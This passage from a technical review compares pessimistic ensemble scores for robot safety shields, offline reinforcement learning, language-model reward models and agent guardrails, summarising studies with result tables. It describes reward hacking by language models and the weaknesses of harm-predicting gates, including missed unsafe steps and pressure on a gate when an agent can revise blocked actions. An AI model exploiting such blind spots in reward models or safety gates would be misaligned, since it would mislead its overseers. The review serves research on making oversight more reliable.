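| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| SafetyPoint | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| SafetyCar | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| SafetyAnt | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

Return, the total reward in an episode, rose on four of the five benchmarks, and cost never increased. Most budget violations occurred when the budget was close to zero. A version that blocked actions outright gave similar results in most cases, but in SafetyHalfCheetah its reward and cost were both higher.

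The shield looks too cautious on SafetyHalfCheetah. The budgets ranged uniformly from 0 to 5, averaging about 2.5. In the test of adaptation over successive episodes, the shield reduced the agent's average cost from 1.84 to 0.35, about a seventh of the average budget. The shield may have prevented some violations of the smallest budgets, but much of the cost it avoided was probably within the limit.

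In about 20% of SafetyHalfCheetah decisions made with budget remaining, none of the sampled actions passed the check. Increasing the sample from 1 action to 16 barely changed this. The figure never exceeded 3% in the other benchmarks with continuous movement. Kwon and colleagues link the high rate on SafetyHalfCheetah to the large errors that the shield's model of the robot's movements made there.

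Kwon and colleagues' theoretical guarantee limits how far an episode can exceed its budget to the sum, over all steps, of the errors in the critics and the movement model, plus the extra predicted cost of not choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost. If these came to 0.05 per step, an episode of 200 steps could exceed its budget by 10, which is twice the largest budget in SafetyHalfCheetah. They say that the result does not certify the shield as safe.

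Safety also got worse when the agents ran for longer than they had in training. In SafetyPoint, average cost rose from 1.7 in the 20th episode to 11.5 in the 100th, while return nearly halved. In SafetyCar, return fell from 0.91 in the 20th episode to 0.04 in the 50th. Taking the highest of the four critics' predictions offers little protection if all four become unreliable together.

### What the maximum contributed

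The benchmark results are for the whole shield, which also changes how the agent learns to represent its situation. Kwon and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time in SafeDarkRoom.

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield, four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Two critics | 0.836 | 1.360 |
| One critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Four critics, without learning to predict movements | 0.770 | 1.747 |
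| Learning to predict movements, without the shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| SCARED alone | 0.625 | 1.660 |

With only one critic, there is no maximum to take, but the system still earned a higher return at a lower cost than SCARED. Four critics did better than one on both measures, but two had a higher cost than one. Return rose with the number of critics, whereas more critics should have reduced both return and cost if the maximum only made the shield stricter. The likely reason is that adding critics also changes training, since the agent learns from several estimates of cost and reward.

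An appendix compares the maximum with the mean of the same four critics. A step passes the test if the cost predicted before it is at least as high as the cost of that step plus the discounted cost predicted for the steps after it. Otherwise, the earlier prediction was too low, judged by the critics' later prediction. The table shows the percentage of steps that passed.

| Benchmark | Mean of the critics | Maximum of the critics |
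|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| SafetyPoint | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| SafetyCar | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| SafetyAnt | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The maximum did better on three benchmarks and worse on two. Its largest improvement was in SafetyCar, where the average shortfall fell from 11.0 to 0.1 in the critics' units. In SafetyPoint, the shortfall rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The maximum can fail this test more often than the mean because it raises both the earlier and later predictions, and it raises the later one more if the critics disagree more about the later position.

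This test measures the consistency of the predictions, not the agent's safety. Kwon and colleagues don't report the return or cost for a shield that used the mean, so their results can't show whether the maximum made the agent safer or whether the mean with a smaller allowance would have done as well.

They contrast their shield with filters based on reachability analysis, which works out the positions from which a robot can still avoid failure. A reachability filter intervenes before the robot leaves that region, even if the next step is harmless. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy applied this analysis inside a learned model of the world, and Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy published a version that accounts for uncertainty. The filter can use an ensemble to estimate that uncertainty and treat positions where the members disagree strongly as failures to avoid. Such a filter takes a maximum over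 uncertainty, rather than over predicted harm, only if it acts on the most uncertain position along a route. It would still allow a dangerous action if all members wrongly agreed that the robot was safe.

### Return and cost do not reveal false alarms

These studies mostly measured how well the robot did its task and how much harm it caused. Kahn and colleagues reported speeds and crashes, Lütjens and colleagues reported collisions, and Kwon and colleagues reported return and cost. Eysenbach and colleagues also counted how often their robot abandoned an action in each gridworld cell, but they didn't count how many of those actions it could have undone.

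Return is a poor substitute for the false-alarm rate. A shield can raise many false alarms without reducing return if the robot always has an equally good alternative action, and it can reduce return even when it raises none if every fast route is dangerous. The 39% loss of return in SafetyHalfCheetah could come from both unnecessary and justified interventions, although the unused budget suggests that many were unnecessary.

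Researchers can count false alarms directly in a simulator. Whenever the shield blocks an action, they can save the robot's position, carry out the action in a copy of the simulation, and see whether harm follows. Repeating this many times would give the action's probability of harm, which would depend on what the robot did next. A fast turn may be harmless if the robot brakes immediately but dangerous if it keeps accelerating. Researchers could then compare the maximum and the mean at equal false-alarm rates.

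## Pessimistic value estimates learned from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn how to act from a fixed set of records, such as past medical treatments or logged drives. Each record gives a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. If the agent overestimates an action that the records rarely show, it cannot discover the mistake during training by trying the action, as a robot in a simulator could. Researchers in this field have therefore relied heavily on pessimistic ensembles, some with hundreds of members. Most of these ensembles predict reward, so the cautious score is the lowest prediction rather than the highest.

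### Why the best-looking action disappoints

A value function estimates the total future reward that follows from an action, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its value, just as the simulated robots underestimated the costs of the actions they chose. If the errors in the estimates average zero, then

expected highest estimate ≥ true value of the best action,

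because the highest estimate can't be lower than the estimate for the truly best action, which is right on average. The chosen action can't be worth more than the best one, so its estimate is too high on average whenever errors affect the choice.

The effect is worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. Suppose one action appears often in the records, and the agent correctly estimates its value as 10. Nine other actions appear rarely. Each is worth 8, but its estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the nine estimates averages 12.5, and the agent chooses one of these worse actions 93% of the time.

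The table shows how an ensemble of five independent estimates changes this. The last column covers a different case, in which the only alternative to the familiar action is a rare action whose true value is 12.

| Score for each action | Chooses one of the nine worse actions | Chooses the rare, better action |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 93% | 75% |
| Mean of five | 47% | 93% |
| Minimum of five | 0.9% | 23% |

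The minimum almost eliminates the bad choices, but it also makes the agent pass over a better action about three times in four. Subtracting a constant from every mean would not change the agent's choice, because the agent only compares actions with each other. A mean with a stricter threshold therefore can't replace the minimum in this setting. The penalty has to be larger for actions with less certain estimates.

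As with predicted costs, training can pass the error on to earlier actions, including well-recorded ones. The agent usually adjusts its estimate for a recorded action towards the recorded reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next action it would take, and that action may not appear in the records.

### The minimum over many value functions

An and colleagues started from soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates. They increased the number of networks from two to N and used the lowest of the N estimates, both to compute training targets and to improve the agent's behaviour. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, their expected minimum is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and their expected maximum is the mean plus the same multiple. The multiple grows slowly with N, only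 doubling from about 1.5 for ten networks to about 3.0 for 500.

The penalty, which is the gap between the mean and the minimum, was rightly much larger for random actions than for actions like those in the records, and the difference widened as N grew.

The main test used 18 sets of records from three simulated robots: a two-legged "halfcheetah", a one-legged hopper and a walker. The agents that produced the records ranged from random to expert. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100, soft actor-critic with two networks averaged 16.2, and the version with N networks averaged 84.5. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading method, directly lowers the values of actions outside the records. It averaged 73.7.

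An and colleagues also tested REM, an ensemble method that trains its networks on randomly weighted averages of their estimates. They adapted it to the same base algorithm and tried up to 1,000 networks, but its best results averaged only 6.2. This is strong evidence that averaging alone does not control the selection effect, although REM's inventors designed it for tasks with a small set of possible actions, not for continuous movement.

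Taking the minimum required only 10 networks for the halfcheetah and 20 for most walker datasets, but 200 to 500 for the hopper. An and colleagues chose these sizes by trying several, but a designer who has only recorded data can't run each candidate agent to see which size works.

### Disagreement in the right places

An and colleagues concluded that so many networks were needed because their slopes were similar. Suppose two networks give a recorded action a value of 10, and both predict that the value rises by 2 if the robot pushes slightly harder. Their minimum for the harder push is 12, with no penalty, even if the data contain no such push. If one network had predicted a fall of 2 instead, the minimum would be 8. Adding networks makes it more likely that at least one has a different slope, but it takes a lot of computation.

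Their alternative, EDAC, adds a training penalty when two networks' values change in the same direction around a recorded action, though the networks can still agree about the action itself. EDAC averaged 85.2, using 10 networks for the halfcheetah and walker and 50 for the hopper. On one hopper dataset, 50 networks scored 7.3 without the penalty and 101.6 with it. 500 networks without the penalty scored about the same as 50 with it.

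Forcing the networks to disagree about the recorded actions did not work. On a walker dataset from an expert, the best of three settings for this method reached a return of 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the networks' estimates had a standard deviation of 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. An ensemble for a risk gate also needs much less disagreement about familiar actions than about unfamiliar ones, because disagreement about familiar actions raises false alarms.

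Too much diversity lowered some scores. When An and colleagues raised the weight of EDAC's diversity penalty from 1 to 5, the hopper's score on one set of mixed-quality records fell from 101.0 to 20.6. Any diversity penalty reduced the score on records from a random agent, while the score on expert records barely changed. An agent that learns from poor behaviour has to depart from it to do well, so it loses more from excessive caution.

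Combining two forms of pessimism could also make value estimates too low. CQL already lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, and increasing its ensemble from 2 networks to 100 reduced its hopper score from 61.9 to 43.7.

### Members that share their targets

An and colleagues train all their networks on one target, computed from the minimum of the networks' estimates. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this common practice undermines the pessimism it is meant to provide. They recommend training each network using only its own estimates for later steps, so that the networks stay independent, and combining the estimates only when choosing actions.

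The difference resembles the earlier one between choosing the worst case by step and by route. With shared targets, the agent subtracts a penalty at every step and passes the result back, whereas with independent targets, each network learns its own estimate of the value of the whole future, and the spread of those estimates determines a single penalty. If ten steps each contribute an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, adding the standard deviations gives 10, but the standard deviation of the total error is only √10, or about 3.2.

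Shared targets can also produce the opposite error. Networks generalise, so raising the estimate for one action may lower it for another. Suppose the error in action X's estimate is the sum of its own error, with a standard deviation of 1, and −0.8 times action Y's error, which has a standard deviation of 2. Shared targets combine the two standard deviations, which gives a penalty of 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Subtracting this negative penalty raises the "pessimistic" estimate above the ordinary one. Independent targets combine the errors first and then take the standard deviation of the result. If the two errors are independent, the penalty is √(1² + 0.8² × 2²) = 1.89. This penalty can never be negative because it is itself a standard deviation.

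Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that this can happen for infinitely wide networks, using the mean minus one standard deviation. They then ran 1,000 small simulations with linear models and discarded those in which learning could have diverged. In 221 of the simulations, at least one action received a bonus.

Their own method, MSG, uses independent targets and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, usually 4 or 8. The minimum of four networks can't be more than 1.73 standard deviations below their mean, so this is a much harsher penalty. The comparison with shared targets had two parts:

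- On the hopper, walker and halfcheetah tasks, a shared minimum over four networks did as well as MSG. With 64 networks, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's was stable.
- In mazes where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, shared targets failed completely with either 4 or 64 networks. In one large maze, MSG scored 46.8 with four networks and 72.6 with 64. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6.

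The first result is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' success using hundreds of networks and a shared minimum. The two groups used different implementations and settings, and neither tested the other's exact arrangement. The maze results are the stronger evidence for independence, because the agent must combine pieces of many recorded routes and errors can accumulate over a long path.

Independent training does not help if the records are too narrow. When they contain only expert behaviour, the networks have no examples of bad actions to generalise from. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that such data, and robots with chaotic movements, sometimes required a second penalty on actions outside the records.

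### Ensembles that predict the next situation

An agent can also learn a model of how its world responds to actions and practise inside it. But it may find places where the model's errors make actions look better than they are. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained four such models and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a HALT state with a large negative reward and stays there.

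One outlying model can trigger this rule, just as it can raise a maximum, and the rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the predictions are drawn from one normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.06 standard deviations for four models and 3.08 for ten.

Without the halt rule, the agent at first did about as well as older methods, but on three of the four robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of training. With the rule, learning was stable. The agent's return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its return in the real simulator, as the theory predicts.

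Kidambi and colleagues concede that the detector may mark a situation as unknown even though the models predict it accurately, because the agent can't guarantee their accuracy. Such a false alarm may block the best course of action. Their bound on the resulting loss includes a term proportional to the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the best policy would first reach a situation marked unknown. With γ at 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 when T is 10 but less than 0.01 when T is 500. They also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss of roughly this kind when the records don't cover what the best policy does.

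In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replaced the halt with a gradual penalty. Each of their models predicts a range of possible next situations, and the agent's reward falls by a multiple of the largest standard deviation that any model predicts. The agent can therefore accept a few risky steps if the reward is high enough. They used the maximum rather than the mean "to be more conservative and robust", and acknowledged that this measure has no theoretical guarantee.

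MOReL uses the largest distance between any two models' predictions, while MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any model gives, so MOPO can miss a disagreement between confident models. If one model predicts that the robot will be at position 1, another predicts position 9, and each gives a standard deviation of 0.1, MOReL's measure is 8 and MOPO's is only 0.1.

MOPO's penalty improved the score on 11 of 12 standard datasets. It also let agents go well beyond the recorded behaviour. A halfcheetah trained with the penalty learned to jump from records of running. Its return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for training without the penalty.

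On the twelfth dataset, which mixed records from an expert hopper and a weaker one, the penalty lowered the score. MOPO scored 23.7, the same method without the penalty scored 56.0, and an agent that copied the records scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records contain it.

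### Does a maximum track error better than the spread?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared such penalties with the models' true prediction errors. They first tested each ensemble on records from other agents. They then trained agents without any penalty, selected those whose returns the models most overestimated, and replayed their imagined episodes in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, where 1 means that both rank all cases identically.

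| Penalty | Halfcheetah, other records | Hopper, other records | Halfcheetah, exploited errors | Hopper, exploited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The last penalty combines the models' disagreement with the average noise they predict. It was slightly better than both maxima in every column, so taking a maximum gave no advantage in ranking errors. However, these correlations weight all cases equally, and a gate depends mostly on how well a score separates the few worst cases from the rest.

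For the halfcheetah, every penalty in the table was much less accurate on the errors that agents had learned to exploit, so a test on ordinary records would have overstated the penalties' reliability under optimisation. Lu and colleagues also found that the better penalties tracked prediction error more closely than they tracked distance from the records. These penalties could be low for very unfamiliar situations, which is useful if the models predict those situations well.

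### Recent use and single-network substitutes

These methods date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers now treat them mainly as reference points. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method of its type. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, uses MOPO and MOReL as its examples of offline learning with a model. *VIPO* (2025) still uses MOPO's maximum, the largest predicted deviation, to compare the uncertainty of its own models with that of MOPO's models.

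Much of the interest in alternatives comes from the time and memory that large ensembles need. In An and colleagues' tests, 500 small networks took only about twice as long to train as the standard two, because they ran in parallel, but they used four times as much memory. An ensemble of networks the size of a language model would need far more of both. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three less demanding designs in which the members share most of their weights. These were competitive on the simpler tasks but failed in the mazes under most settings, so sharing weights may weaken an ensemble much as sharing targets does.

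Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, dispense with the ensemble. They fix a network g with random weights and invent a reward for which g is the correct value function:

invented reward = g(current action) − γ·g(next action).

A second network, u, then learns values from this reward using the recorded situations. If the records cover everything the agent's policy would do, u can reproduce g. Otherwise, a difference between u and g remains, and its square measures the uncertainty.

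Suppose γ is 0.7 and the policy's third action never appears in the records. The second network never learns a value for that action, so its value might differ from g by 1. The target for the second action uses this value, so the difference there is 0.7, and the difference for the first action is 0.49. The method therefore detects a gap in the records before the agent reaches it, which a detector based only on the current action would not do.

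Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of independent value functions. In gridworld tests where agents had to reject tasks they couldn't do, the method performed as well as large ensembles with much less computation.

This can replace an ensemble in a mean-plus-deviation score but not in a maximum, because the same variance can result from one member predicting disaster or from all of them differing moderately. A designer who wants the one member's warning, for example to show a reviewer which assumption leads to harm, still needs separate predictors.

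### An alarm that never trains a policy

The case for pessimism is strongest when an optimiser searches for high estimates. A gate is under less pressure of this kind when it checks proposals from an agent that doesn't know the gate's score, since nothing steers the proposals towards the gate's errors. The pressure returns if the agent can revise a blocked action and try again, and it would probably be stronger if the agent were trained against the gate, as Lu and colleagues' results on exploited errors suggest.

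The lesson about shared targets applies only to gates that learn from their own estimates. A gate that predicts the total harm over the rest of a task usually learns from its own later estimates, so its designer has to decide whether the ensemble members share targets. This decision doesn't arise for a gate trained on labelled examples of immediate harm, because its targets come from the labels.

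As with the simulated robots, benchmark scores are a poor guide to a gate's error rates. An offline agent only ranks the available actions, whereas a gate compares each one with a fixed threshold. A penalty that is too large by the same amount for every action therefore leaves the agent's choices unchanged but makes a gate block harmless actions. None of these studies counted how many good actions the pessimistic agent rejected.

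The gate has an advantage over the offline agent because a person can review the actions it blocks. Each harmless action the reviewer finds is a new training example from the region where the members disagreed. The offline agent never gets such examples, because it avoids those actions and its dataset is fixed.

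## Reward-model ensembles and harm predictors for language models

Developers also train language models to raise a learned score, and errors in that score cause the same trouble as an offline agent's overestimates. The score comes from a reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people which answer is better, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual method assumes that

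probability that people prefer answer B to answer A = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If B scores 1 higher than A, the model predicts that people will prefer B about 73% of the time. As with value estimates, the cautious score from an ensemble is the lowest one.

Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With either method, true quality improves at first. If the optimisation continues, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls and then falls, because the reward model overrates a growing share of the chosen answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

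### An experiment in which the true reward is known

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time.

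The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final scoring layer and in the order of the data. The researchers compared three ways of combining the members' scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

The experiments took best-of-n selection as far as 12,500 answers per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters and accurate labels, all three ensemble scores (the mean, the lowest member and the variance penalty) avoided over-optimisation and raised final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean over-optimised while the other two scores did not.

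The final answers from the three scores were still about equally good. With flipped labels, the gold model scored the answer from the mean above the answer from a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the lowest member and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The difference was larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, where the figures were 50.8% for the mean, 57.9% for the lowest member and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

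Reinforcement learning was also a harder test of the cautious scores. On their own, the lowest member and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues added a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With either cautious score, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably.

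This resembles what Kahn and colleagues found with their quadrotor. The KL penalty discourages all change, including change that every member scores as an improvement, whereas a cautious score mainly discourages answers on which members disagree. When the researchers trained on the mean with flipped labels, the variance among members' scores for the language model's answers grew about 2.5-fold, compared with only about 20% when they added the variance penalty.

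A designer could not have avoided over-optimisation by choosing the best single reward model in advance, because the model with the highest error on held-out data did not lead to over-optimisation, while others with lower error did. The ensemble could be small, since four members did noticeably better than three but a fifth usually added little.

### Is one member that does not overestimate enough?

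Coste and colleagues argue that taking an ensemble's lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, which is the committee argument applied to reward.

The argument guarantees a minimum quality, but quality can still fall. Suppose answer X has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 1, while answer Y has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 2. Each lowest score is below the answer's true reward, yet an optimiser that moves from X to Y raises the lowest score while the true reward drops from 5 to 3. To rule this out, the lowest score would also have to be reasonably close to the true reward.

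The condition must also hold for every answer that the optimiser can reach. Suppose the language model writes 12,500 bad answers, and each reward model greatly overrates a random 10% of them, or 1,250. If the errors of five reward models are independent, the expected number of answers that all five overrate is only 0.125. But if the models share a weakness that affects 1% of the answers, all five overrate at least 125. The lowest score is then too high for each of those answers, and the optimiser can find them.

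Using the lowest score for each answer also raises a technical problem, because training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores. Adding 10 to all of its scores for one prompt leaves its predictions about preferences unchanged. Suppose one member of the ensemble scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 0 and −1. The lowest scores are 0 and −1, so the first answer wins. If the second member's scores were 10 higher, its predictions would be the same, but the lowest scores would be 1 and 2, and the second answer would win.

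In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless without a common zero point. They add a small training penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

### Members with different pretraining

The members of the ensembles described so far shared a pretrained language model, so they may also have shared its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed in their starting weights and in the sample of text they saw. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size.

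The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The largest models agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But they often disagreed with one another about which of many summaries was best. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared the same pretraining, and 26% of the time if they did not.

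Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model judged how often the selected answer beat one the language model produced without selection. The table gives these win rates for the ensembles whose models differed in pretraining, using the best of 64 answers for summaries and the best of 32 for a helpful assistant.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Mean | Mean − 1 deviation | Lowest |
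|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, small | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, medium | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, large | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, small | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, medium | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, large | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

Selecting answers by the lowest score beat selecting by the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models, and by less than a point. This comparison doesn't depend on a threshold, because every rule selects exactly one answer per prompt. Using the lowest score therefore led to different answers than using the mean, and they were slightly worse on average.

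The result fits the earlier calculation, in which the mean performed better when most members detected a hazard. Every reward model has some ability to judge a summary, so averaging reduces noise, while the lowest score depends on whichever member underrates the summary most. The test measures average quality, so it can't show how the two rules would compare on a rare, serious fault that only one member detects.

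Different pretraining helped whether the ensemble used the mean or the lowest score. With the largest reward models, the mean of five with different pretraining won on 90.0% of summaries, compared with 87.3% for five with shared pretraining. For the assistant, the choice between mean and lowest score mattered more than the pretraining. The mean of five with shared pretraining won 80.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the lowest score of five with different pretraining.

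Reinforcement learning again made the weaknesses clearer. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the assistant on the smallest reward models and lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's average score for the assistant fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five that shared pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five that did not. When the standard deviation was subtracted from this last ensemble's mean, the score fell by more, from 1.70 to 0.64.

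Even these scores may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. A language model not trained on those preferences detected more reward hacking.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five habits that the language models acquired in training and that ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent. After training, roughly 50% of the helpful assistant's answers contained a list, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. Models trained to summarise news accurately wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

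When all members reward the same habit, the lowest score rises along with the mean. The researchers give the example of a long reply that never answers the question but gets a positive score from every member. The ensemble in this experiment used the mean. Using the lowest score might have made the lists somewhat less common, since training on individual members produced lists in about half the answers for only three of the five.

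Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same extrapolation error. If longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, for example, all five members may give a very long summary a very high score.

This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues reached more optimistic conclusions. Their labels came from another reward model, whose preferences may be easier for small reward models to learn than real people's.

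### Cheaper ensembles and a test for unfamiliar answers

Pretraining several language models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one several times, and most later work has tried to reduce the compute further. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three small scoring layers to one shared network. In reinforcement learning scored by a gold reward model, this design did about as well as three separate reward models. It needed one pass through the training data, while each separate model needed three.

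The saving comes from sharing nearly everything, so these members probably share even more errors than Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuned ones. Comparing them with separate models that had the same pretraining wouldn't reveal this, since those models already have much in common. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews several such designs, members that each add a small set of trainable weights throughout the network resist reward hacking better than members that differ only in the scoring layer. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one model, which produces a single score, so there is no lowest score to select.

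A different remedy is to measure how unusual an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and best-of-n selection subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward. This can penalise an unusual answer even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it.

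They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a language model of 3 billion parameters. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% when the system chose among 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%. Their network also did better than one trained to reproduce the outputs of a random network, which is the standard version of the technique.

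The network was trained only on GSM8K. On two other benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. The table gives accuracy when choosing among 512 answers.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing typical answers, which are apparently correct more often than the answers the reward model scores highest. A risk gate can't judge safety by how typical an action is. The Swahili conversations in Feng and colleagues' test were unusual but harmless, and a familiar action such as deleting a file may be harmful in the wrong place.

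### Predicting the effects of an agent's action

Reward models score finished answers, but a gate for an agent has to score an action before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action proposed by an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The model describes the immediate change on the screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists the safety policies that these outcomes would violate. A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

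The main reason to look ahead is that harm can be delayed. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's version of Python to run a project. The project then runs, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

The table compares SafePred to using no guardrail and to HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current situation. OS-Harm covers misuse and mistakes in desktop programs, and WASP covers hidden malicious instructions on web pages.

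| Guardrail | OS-Harm: tasks within policy | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: tasks within policy | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Task completion rose along with safety, probably because the guardrail helps the agent plan as well as blocking its actions. In tasks with delayed risks, completion fell to 15.9% without the explanations of risk and to 20.5% without the revised plans.

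Chen and colleagues also had four guardrails label each step in recorded WASP tasks as safe or unsafe.

| Guardrail | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 2.5% | 89.4% |
| SafePred | 4.5% | 90.6% |
| HarmonyGuard | 5.2% | 89.5% |
| GuardAgent | 6.2% | 78.9% |

With a false-alarm rate of 4.5% per step, about 60% of harmless 20-step tasks would have at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. SafePred can recover from many of these false alarms because the agent gets another attempt.

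The figures also imply that misses were at least as common as false alarms. SafePred mislabelled 9.4% of all steps. False alarms made up at most 4.5% of all steps, so at least 4.9% were unsafe steps that it passed. The corresponding minimum is 8.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which had the fewest false alarms.

The results depended heavily on which language model made the predictions. With the two best predictors, the agent completed 35% and 38% of the OS-Harm tasks, compared with 22% without a guardrail. With four others, it completed between 19% and 24%. Chen and colleagues report that weaker predictors often misclassified reasonable exploration as serious risk.

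### When prediction does not make an agent safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of guardrail with newer models. It compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction and ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the prediction. The table shows how the results of the gated agents differed from those of the agents with no predictions. The safety and completion scores run from 0 to 100 and come from office-style digital tasks. The last column gives the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

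| Agent | Safety score | Completion score | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

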